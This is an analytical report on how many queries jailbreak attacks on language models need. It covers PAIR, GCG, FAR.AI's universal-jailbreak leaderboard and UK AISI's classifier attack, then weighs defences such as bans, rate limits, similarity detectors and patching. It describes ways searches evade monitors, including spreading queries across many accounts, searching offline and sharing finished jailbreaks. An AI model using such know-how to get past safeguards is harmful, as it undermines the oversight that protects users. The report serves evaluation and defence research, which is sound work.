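The 2026 count of 35.3 calls for PAIR includes calls to the attacker model, and PAIR makes one of those for each query to the target. The count therefore corresponds to about 18 target queries, well within the original range, so it doesn't show that PAIR has become less efficient.

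Counting only target calls also narrows the lead of the newest method, SLIP. It uses no separate attacker model, so most of its 7.9 calls go to the target. X-Teaming's 9.5 calls include those to its attacker models, so it may well send the target fewer queries than SLIP. According to the SLIP paper's abstract, SLIP needs three to six times fewer calls than earlier methods. That fits PAIR and TAP, but X-Teaming needs only 1.2 times as many calls as SLIP, and ActorBreaker 1.5 times. Each query in a multi-turn attack includes the earlier conversation, so eight of them can use more tokens than eight separate prompts.

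The ranking changes with the target. SLIP took 5.1 calls per success on GPT-5.1 but 22.6 on Claude Opus 4.5, where X-Teaming took 12.2. SLIP succeeded on slightly more requests on Opus, 61% compared with 57%. The extra requests were probably harder, which would raise its mean calls per success.

PAIR succeeded on 49% of requests against GPT-5.1 and 3.7% against Opus 4.5, yet it took 52.7 calls per success on GPT-5.1 and only 28.4 on Opus. These counts leave out failed requests. If each failed request ran to PAIR's original cap of 90, failures would add about 93 target queries per success on GPT-5.1 and about 2,300 on Opus. The same adjustment raises Chao and colleagues' figure for GPT-4, at a success rate of 48%, from 23.7 to about 121 queries per success, and their figure for Llama 2, at 4%, from 56.0 to about 2,200.

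### Why GCG has so many different counts

GCG, which is often compared with these methods, needs the gradients of a model the searcher can run locally. Each step scores a batch of candidate prompts, so GCG's query count depends on whether each step or each candidate counts as one query.

Chao and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 queries. Their results list this as the queries per success for both Vicuna, where GCG succeeded on 56% of requests, and Llama 2, where it succeeded on 2%. But 256,000 is the budget for one request. Including queries on failed requests, the total per success is about 457,000 on Vicuna and 12.8 million on Llama 2.

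GCG also appears with a count of 5,120, which is ten steps of 512 candidates, so it probably describes a much shorter run. The introduction to the PAIR paper calls PAIR's twenty queries a more than 250-fold improvement over GCG, which implies about 5,000 queries for GCG. If GCG needed 256,000 queries, the improvement would be 12,800-fold. The 250-fold figure may be left over from an earlier comparison.

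*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) allows each attack ten queries per request and counts a GCG step as one query. Each step evaluates 128 candidates, so GCG's ten queries would count as 1,280 under Chao and colleagues' rule. An attacker can also run GCG on an open model and send only the finished prompt to a commercial one, which takes a single query. When Chao and colleagues did this with the prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 57% worked on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4.

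The gap between GCG and PAIR is much smaller in time or computation than in queries, where it is 256,000 against 10. In Chao and colleagues' tests, PAIR took 34 seconds on average to jailbreak Vicuna and GCG took 1.8 hours, about 190 times as long, though on different hardware. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimated how many arithmetic operations each attack needs to succeed on half of a set of requests. For Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, they report about 400 trillion for GCG, 39 trillion for PAIR and 23 trillion for an attack that picks from eight fixed templates.

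Those totals seem to leave out most of the judge's computation, even though the paper's formula includes it. The judge has eight billion parameters and processes about 2,000 tokens per answer. At two operations per parameter per token, judging one answer takes about 32 trillion operations, more than the whole published total for the template attack. Including this computation would probably narrow the gap between GCG and the others further.

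### When success rates can be compared

Success rates are also hard to compare when methods get different numbers of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes an earlier study that compared GCG with a method that samples many answers under different settings. GCG succeeded on 31% of requests and the sampling method on 89%. But the sampling method got credit for a request if any of its 392 answers passed, while GCG had only one answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would pass 98% of the time with 392 tries.

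The paper also tested repetition alone by sending plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with very random sampling, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries each, the best method reached 88% on the same model and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they are still a strong reason to require new attacks to beat plain repetition with the same number of tries.

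For two rates to be comparable, the paper argues, they must estimate the same kind of quantity, and the measurements must be accurate. A shared judge doesn't guarantee the second condition. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

*t*α + *f*(1 − α),

where *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* is the share of failures it wrongly passes. Suppose two targets both have a true rate of 50%. On the first, the judge recognises 90% of successes and passes 30% of failures. On the second, the figures are 76% and 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the first target appears to fail on 60% of requests and the second on 46%.

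The choice of requests also matters. The same paper checked ten requests about political activities that the comparison of 17 methods had treated as harmful. Only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that even among plainly harmful requests, the computation needed to break a single model varied by up to about five times between categories of harm.

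One remedy is to test all systems with the same evaluator and compare each system's results under attack with its results without an attack. MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* does this by reporting how far a system's share of safe answers drops under publicly known attacks. A large difference between two systems in such a test is informative. But when papers use different query caps, judges and requests, those choices alone may explain even a threefold difference in query counts.

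### FAR.AI's test of four deployed models

FAR.AI's leaderboard of universal jailbreaks holds most of these choices fixed. For its tests in June and July 2026, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the nonprofit built 1,000 random attacks from 67 building blocks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from the same blocks. Some attacks included a fixed follow-up message, but none adapted to the target's answers.

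The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each attack was first tested on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, it was tested on 24 new requests in that domain. If it worked on half of those, it was tested on the full set of 72, where it had to reach 75% to count as universal.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
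|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

The $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so they include spending on failed attacks. The first round alone took 40 attempts per attack, or 40,000 per model, which is about 630 attempts per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and 2,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some attempts took more than one query. The expert's knowledge made a large difference. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

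FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates what $58 bought. It describes an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested, but in the full report an attack had to be universal in only one domain to count, and none was universal in biology for Grok 4.5.

Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak in a particular domain. The attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and confirms the survivors on about 100. Outside biology, the estimates range from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

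These estimates add queries when the successful attacks resemble each other, on the grounds that one group of similar attacks is harder to find than many scattered ones. That reasoning doesn't suit the attacker in their model, who tries candidates in random order. If 63 of 1,000 attacks work, the attacker needs about 16 tries on average to find one, whether the 63 are separate ideas or versions of a single idea. Resemblance matters more to the developer, who might be able to block all the similar attacks with one fix.

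The two methods rank the models in the same order but the domains in different orders. The announcement gives cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24 per universal jailbreak. In the second set of estimates, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where the search found a universal jailbreak, at $206.

### What a search that finds nothing proves

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the 3/*N* rule puts universal jailbreaks at no more than about 0.3% of such attacks. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so a very large number could still exist among the combinations nobody tried.

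The $14,200 figure comes from the same 0.3%. If fewer than three attacks in 1,000 are universal, a search has to try at least 333 attacks on average to find one. Timm and colleagues say that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak if one exists, which confuses the average cost with the minimum. If the share were exactly 0.3%, one attacker in ten would succeed within 35 attacks, at a cost of about $1,500.

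It seems safer to read the $14,200 figure as a common cut-off, since it also can't be a separate estimate for each model. The formula multiplies the number of attacks by the number of queries per attack and the price of a query. Yet the report gives the same figure for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, whether or not the attacker screens candidates cheaply.

When a judge misses real successes, a search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 answers. After rechecking the disagreements, they found that the judge had counted 2.3% of failures as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. If that miss rate applies equally to all jailbreaks, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. An attack that works on 90% would pass the final round only about one time in six.

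In biology, the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks, so an attack that worked on every request would score 67% on average and usually fail the test. The test is less strict than this suggests if the misses were mostly partial answers, which is possible. Ten of the expert's attacks did pass in biology against Grok 4.3, an earlier model. Still, finding no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weak evidence that their biology safeguards are strong.

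Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't affect comparisons between models. They found similar miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, at 25% and 23%. But the rechecked sample contained no real jailbreaks for Claude and GPT models, so the judge's miss rate on them couldn't be measured. The large gap between the two pairs of models would probably remain with a better judge, but the zeros might change.

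Other kinds of attack can succeed where this search failed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target, partly because they cost too much to run on every combination. Its announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

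### Automated and human searches against leading classifiers

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that it found a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries ($330) and one against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with about 800,000 ($210). Both searches used one-bit feedback and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

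These prices are close to the $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the Anthropic search took about 300 times as many queries as the number of attempts FAR.AI's first round needed per universal jailbreak. Each query cost about 0.05 cents in the Anthropic search and up to 12 cents in FAR.AI's, presumably because a blocked prompt produces hardly any text to pay for. You therefore can't judge how visible a search is to the provider from its price alone. UK AISI acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of queries with repeated blocks would probably have gotten ordinary accounts banned, so it is important for providers to monitor across queries.

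The Institute also judged success differently from FAR.AI. It scored answers to questions that the search hadn't used, based on the technical details each answer contained. Against Anthropic's system, the average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with some further prompting. Against OpenAI's, it reached 75.6%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack on its system would have qualified as a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report flaws.

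People had found the Constitutional Classifiers much harder to break. UK AISI says the system had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming, with only one fully successful attack. To send 660,000 queries in 3,700 hours, a person would have to write one every 20 seconds. A single success gives only a rough estimate of how often people succeed. If successes occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% range runs from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours.

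The $330 leaves out most of the human work behind the automated search. The method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the Institute's help. The search also dealt only with the classifier, and the Institute used a separate jailbreak, found by people, to get past the model's own refusals. Since 3,700 hours is about two years of full-time work for one person, the gap in total effort may be much smaller than a comparison with $330 would imply. But a working program can repeat the search for a few hundred dollars, while people may need thousands of hours to succeed again.

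Query totals alone can't explain why the program succeeded. The red-teamers in Cunningham and colleagues' later test sent 569,000 queries, almost as many as the Institute's search used against Anthropic's system, and found no universal jailbreak. But they faced a newer version of the classifiers, and people working separately can't build on each other's failed prompts as a single search can.

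## Defences that raise the number of queries

UK AISI ran its 660,000-query search on accounts exempt from bans, so the count measures only how hard the classifier was to beat. An ordinary attacker also faces whatever action the developer takes against accounts with many blocked prompts. Some defences raise the number of queries a search needs, while others, such as bans, end the search before it reaches that number.

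### Revealing less in each answer

Hiding token probabilities and reasoning reduces the information an adaptive search gets from each query. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, attacks needed about ten times as many queries without access to the logits.

The length of an answer can leak information too. Anthropic's output classifier can stop an answer partway through, and a user who sees the text as it appears can tell where it stopped. With 1,000 possible stopping points, this could reveal up to 10 bits, compared with one bit for a plain block. The system in *DoubtProbe* avoids this leak when it checks a prompt. The model starts writing immediately, but the system holds back the text until the check is finished. Holding back text for a check on the whole answer would annoy honest users, who would wait 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer at 50 tokens a second.

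A developer can't hide from users whether they got an answer, and UK AISI's search needed only that one bit. Hiding other information doesn't slow Best-of-N at all, because that method makes no use of failed answers.

### Making successful prompts rarer

A filter that halves the share of prompts that succeed doubles the average number of queries a random search needs. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of test prompts from 86% to 4.4%, which would raise that average from 1.2 queries to 23.

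The filter also blocks more legitimate requests as it gets stricter. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its cybersecurity classifiers block as a precaution. It made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

A low success rate on single prompts may be a poor predictor of how often longer attacks succeed. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 commercial models. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded nearly 25% of the time over a whole conversation, about nine times the single-prompt rate. The success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from low single digits to between 11% and 16% for the Claude models.

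Some of this increase may just reflect extra tries. If each message to GPT-5.4 had the single-prompt success rate of about 2.8%, ten messages would be enough to reach about 25%. The two tests must also differ in more than length, because Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts. An attacker with several turns could always open with the single prompt, so a longer attack should never do worse on the same requests.

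### Adding randomness

Suppose a classifier gives each prompt a score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. A prompt that scores 0.48 always passes and one that scores 0.52 never does, so a searcher can tell them apart with two queries. If the system adds random noise to every score, the first prompt might pass 55% of the time and the second 45%. The searcher then needs about 390 queries for each prompt to tell them apart, by the formula for comparing two success rates.

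The same noise sometimes lets through prompts that a fixed threshold would always stop. If the noise is normally distributed, a prompt scoring 0.70 passes about 10% of the time, so an attacker who wants one answer can repeat it until it passes. The noise also lets the attacker learn which of two such prompts scores lower, which is impossible when a fixed threshold stops both every time. A prompt scoring 0.68 passes about 13% of the time, and about 2,700 queries per prompt would be enough to show that it is better than the one scoring 0.70.

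A developer can avoid both problems with noise that only ever adds blocks, but some of those blocks fall on honest users.

*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong et al., 2025) lists several defences that involve altered or repeated answers. One type sends changed copies of a prompt to the model and checks how much the answers differ to look for an attack. This is meant to classify the prompt more accurately, and any extra noise the searcher sees is a side effect. The developer also has to run the model again for each copy.

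### Rate limits and bans

A rate limit makes a search take longer. At 60 queries a minute, 660,000 queries take 7.6 days, and at 1,000 a day they take 660 days. An attacker with 100 accounts can divide either figure by 100.

Query limits also matter for random sampling. If one query in 1,000 succeeds, an account capped at 100 queries has a 9.5% chance of at least one success, but ten such accounts together have a 63% chance. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which is a reason to cap queries.

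Bans make the attacker pay in accounts. If a search of *Q* queries has a share *f* flagged as harmful, and the developer bans each account after *b* flags, the search uses up about

*Qf*/*b*

accounts. Assume that the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries and that the developer bans an account after 10 flags. The search then draws 330,000 flags and uses up 33,000 accounts, each of which lasts for about 20 queries. The table shows how much this depends on the assumptions.

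| Share of queries flagged | Ban after 1 flag | Ban after 10 flags | Ban after 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 330,000 accounts | 33,000 accounts | 3,300 accounts |
| 10% | 66,000 accounts | 6,600 accounts | 660 accounts |
| 1% | 6,600 accounts | 660 accounts | 66 accounts |

Half is a plausible share because the search concentrates on prompts that the classifier blocks on some tries and passes on others. If each account cost one dollar to set up, 33,000 accounts would cost 100 times the $330 that UK AISI paid for the queries. The developer can raise the price of an account by asking for a phone number, a bank card or proof of identity.

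### Detectors that look for runs of similar inputs

Developers can also check queries for signs of a search. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed this for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Attackers who estimate a classifier's gradient have to query many nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do.

Chen and colleagues' detector keeps a history of each user's queries. A small neural network turns each image into a list of 256 numbers and is trained to give similar lists to images that look alike. When a new image arrives, the detector finds the 50 most similar images in the user's history and calculates their average distance from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the system cancels the account. Chen and colleagues measured how hard an attack was by the number of accounts needed to produce one misclassified image.

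One standard attack made 325,200 queries on average and set off the detector 6,377 times. Another made 14,720 queries and set it off 288 times. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that a detector of this kind can fire at most once every *k* + 1 queries, where *k* is the number of neighbours it compares. With *k* = 50, the maximum is about 6,376 detections for the first attack and 288 for the second. The detector therefore fired almost as soon as it could every time, and each account lasted 51 queries.

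Chen and colleagues then tested attacks that disguised the similarity between queries. The most effective succeeded on 76% of images and set off the detector 97 times per image, or once every 138 queries. An attacker using just one account could wait after each detection for old queries to drop out of the history. If the system kept queries for 100 hours, the attacker would have to wait 9,700 hours, or more than a year, for one image.

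An attacker also learns from a ban that something about the recent queries gave them away. Chen and colleagues calculate that each cancelled account could reveal about 5.6 bits of information about the detector. Delaying the ban reduces this. If the system bans accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two, and no account sends more than about a million queries, a ban can occur at only 21 points and reveals at most 4.4 bits. However, the delay may give the attacker up to twice as many queries from each account.

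*Blacklight* (2020) replaced the neural network with fingerprints. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping strips and converts each strip into a code that changes completely if any rounded value in the strip changes. Two nearly identical images still share many codes. The attacks needed several thousand queries to succeed, but the detector often caught them after a handful. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) later argued that attackers can weaken such detectors by adapting to them.

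### The trade-off with false alarms

A looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) tried to put a formal limit on this trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

In their simplest model, an image is a list of *d* numbers. The detector rounds each one to the nearest whole number and flags a query if the rounded list matches an earlier one. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation β to every number. If *r* is the chance that the noise moves one number by more than 0.5, and α is the share of honest queries that the detector flags, the theorem says that

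detection rate ≤ 1 − *r*^*d* × (1 − α).

The term *r*^*d* is the chance that all *d* numbers move that far. But a query escapes detection if even one of them does, which has probability 1 − (1 − *r*)^*d*. The printed bound is therefore true but much too loose. For 3,072 numbers and β = 0.15, *r* is about 0.00086. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the printed formula allows a detection rate of practically 100%, while the corrected one allows at most 7%.

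Raising the false-alarm rate to 1% lifts the corrected limit only to 8%, so in this model the spread of the attacker's queries matters far more than the trade-off in the paper's title. The paper's more general theorem is even weaker, because it limits detection only when the attacker's noise moves an image at least as far as the average distance between two unrelated images.

The experiments are better evidence. Hooda and colleagues tested *Blacklight* and another detector, PIHA, on two image datasets. Both detectors could catch more attack queries only by raising more false alarms, and this trade-off got worse as the attack queries became more spread out.

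Similarity between queries is a weaker sign of an attack when the queries are text, because many honest customers send nearly identical prompts. A company might use one template to sort a million product reviews, changing only the review. A detector for language models therefore needs further evidence, such as how many of the similar prompts a classifier has flagged.

### Monitoring accounts and batches

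*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* acknowledges that its search is hard to stop by judging interactions one at a time but draws many flags. UK AISI therefore recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. It gives banning an account after repeated flags as an example.

A system that pools traffic from different accounts can also detect a search spread across many of them. Suppose the attacker spreads the 660,000 queries over 33,000 accounts. Each account sends only about 20 prompts, but the system can see that prompts from different accounts are related and that half of them are flagged. If it raised an alarm after 1,000 related flags, it would do so after about 2,000 queries, or 0.3% of the search. Using more accounts wouldn't delay the alarm, provided the system recognised the prompts as related.

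The alarm should also depend on the share of prompts flagged. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 1,000, the company with a million product reviews also gets 1,000 related flags. But those are only 0.1% of its prompts, compared with 50% for the search.

Developers have published little about how their monitoring works. Anthropic lists offline monitoring and access controls among the safeguards for Fable 5 but doesn't give their error rates. UK AISI says that Anthropic and OpenAI both developed specific measures against its attack, but doesn't say what they are. OpenAI suspended the account of Limbach and colleagues, which shows that at least some searches lead to a ban, even when the researchers have permission to run them.

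### Wrongful bans

Suppose a developer has 10 million honest accounts, its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts, and it bans any account that collects 10 flags in a month. Someone who sends 200 prompts a month gets a false flag once every five months on average, and the chance of getting ten in one month is practically zero. A business that sends 20,000 prompts a month can expect 20 false flags, so it has a 99.5% chance of being banned. If 1% of the accounts belong to businesses like this, the rule bans about 99,500 of them in the first month.

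False flags also fall more often on people whose work sounds dangerous. If the classifier flags 5% of a security researcher's 200 prompts, the chance of a ban is about 54%. With 10,000 such researchers, that adds about 5,400 wrongful bans.

The developer can avoid most of these by also requiring that at least 20% of an account's prompts are flagged. But this doesn't protect honest people whose requests the classifier blocks by design. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing, in which companies pay specialists to break into their systems, until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. A penetration tester may therefore collect flags as fast as an attacker, and the developer can tell them apart only if it has information about who the customer is.

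Detectors for images have the same problem. Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images, and they note that a real service may need a lower rate. If each query independently carried a 0.1% risk, a user would have a 63% chance of losing the account within 1,000 queries.

Even an accurate detector mostly flags honest users if attackers are rare. Suppose it flags 0.1% of the 10 million honest accounts, or 10,000, and all 100 attackers, who have one account each. About 99% of the flagged accounts are then honest. Ignoring this effect is known as the base-rate fallacy. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates jailbreak detectors under realistic conditions, cites Axelsson's earlier paper on the same problem in detecting computer break-ins. If an attacker uses 33,000 accounts and the detector flags them all, 77% of the flagged accounts are hostile,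 so spreading a search across many accounts can make bans easier to justify.

### Rapid patching

When a developer patches a filter, a search in progress may have to start again. Suppose the search needs *T* days without interruption, each patch wipes out its progress, and patches arrive at random, every *m* days on average. The search then takes an average of

*m*(e^(*T*/*m*) − 1)

days. For a search of seven days, monthly patches barely matter, and weekly patches raise the average to 12 days. With daily patches, it would take about three years.

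Real patches rarely erase everything a searcher has learned, so the true delay is probably much shorter. Best-of-N doesn't learn from earlier queries, so a patch slows it only by making successful prompts rarer.

*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a system that rewrites prompts before they reach the model and automatically updates how it rewrites them each time it receives a prompt from an iterative attack. The aim is for the model to keep refusing minor variations of a prompt it has already refused. According to the paper, the defence also improved the model's performance on harmless tasks.

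Patching also limits how long a finished jailbreak stays useful. If finding one takes 660,000 queries and using it takes two per request, the attacker averages about 68 queries per request over 10,000 requests. If the developer blocks it after 100 requests, the average rises to about 6,600. An AI Frontiers article says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Anthropic had already opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the article appeared.

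Anthropic's draft jailbreak severity scale allows a higher rating when a jailbreak exploits a basic capability that will take a long time to patch. UK AISI warns that its method is a general algorithm, so an attacker could run it again on the improved classifier. The developer would then have to improve the classifier again, and each new version may block more honest requests.

### Searches the developer can't see

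Monitoring works only on queries that reach the developer, so it misses a search that the attacker runs on an open model. Chen and colleagues state that their detector can't catch attacks prepared offline. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, discusses jailbreaks found on small open models that transferred directly to frontier systems.

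Even a low transfer rate greatly weakens a ban. In Chao and colleagues' tests, only 4% of the GCG prompts that had worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4. If each prompt succeeds independently at that rate and every failure draws a flag, an account that lasts ten flags has a 34% chance of at least one success. The attacker then needs about three accounts per success, compared with 33,000 for the search that ran entirely on the target. These models are old, and the rate could be far lower on a system with good classifiers.

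Sharing a finished jailbreak gets around bans more completely, because most of the people who use it never have to search. They send one or two queries per request, and if the jailbreak works, few of those queries trigger a flag. Only monitoring that recognises the jailbreak or catches the harmful answers afterwards would reveal these users.

Attackers can also take their requests to another company. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) makes this point after finding hundreds of universal jailbreaks for one model and none for others. A ban at one company cannot prevent this unless other companies learn of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, lists on its *Publications* page an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and a February 2026 progress update on sharing information about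 threats and vulnerabilities.

### How hard a jailbreak is to find

The number of queries is only part of the money, time and work an attack takes. UK AISI's search used many queries and little money, but took months of specialist work to develop. Some of the successful attacks in FAR.AI's tests used building blocks from public forums and code repositories, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates a person could find in about fifteen minutes of web searching. Bans and rate limits make the first attacker spend more money and time, but hardly affect someone who copies a method that already works.

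In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for attacks that unlock dangerous cyber capabilities. The framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Capability gain measures how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, and capability scope measures how wide a range of tasks this covers. Ease of deployment measures how much skill and supervision the jailbreak needs in use. The fourth factor, ease of discovery, is the closest to query complexity.

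A jailbreak scores 0 for ease of discovery if finding it requires heavy spending on model use, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. It scores 3 if anyone can look up the technique and use it. The four scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how far the other three can move that rating. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

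Anthropic's earlier draft, which Tom's Hardware dates to July 2026, treats discovery similarly. A jailbreak gets the full score if it is public or very easy to find, and 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

Neither scale counts queries directly, so a search like UK AISI's is hard to score. It cost only $330 in model use, which is too little to justify a 0 in the Forum's draft, but it used accounts exempt from bans, and that privileged access would justify a 0. Without the exemption, the attacker might need tens of thousands of accounts, so the score would depend on both how well the developer enforces its bans and how many queries the classifier withstands. Once someone publishes the finished jailbreak, its score could rise from 0 to 3, even though finding another would take as many queries as before.
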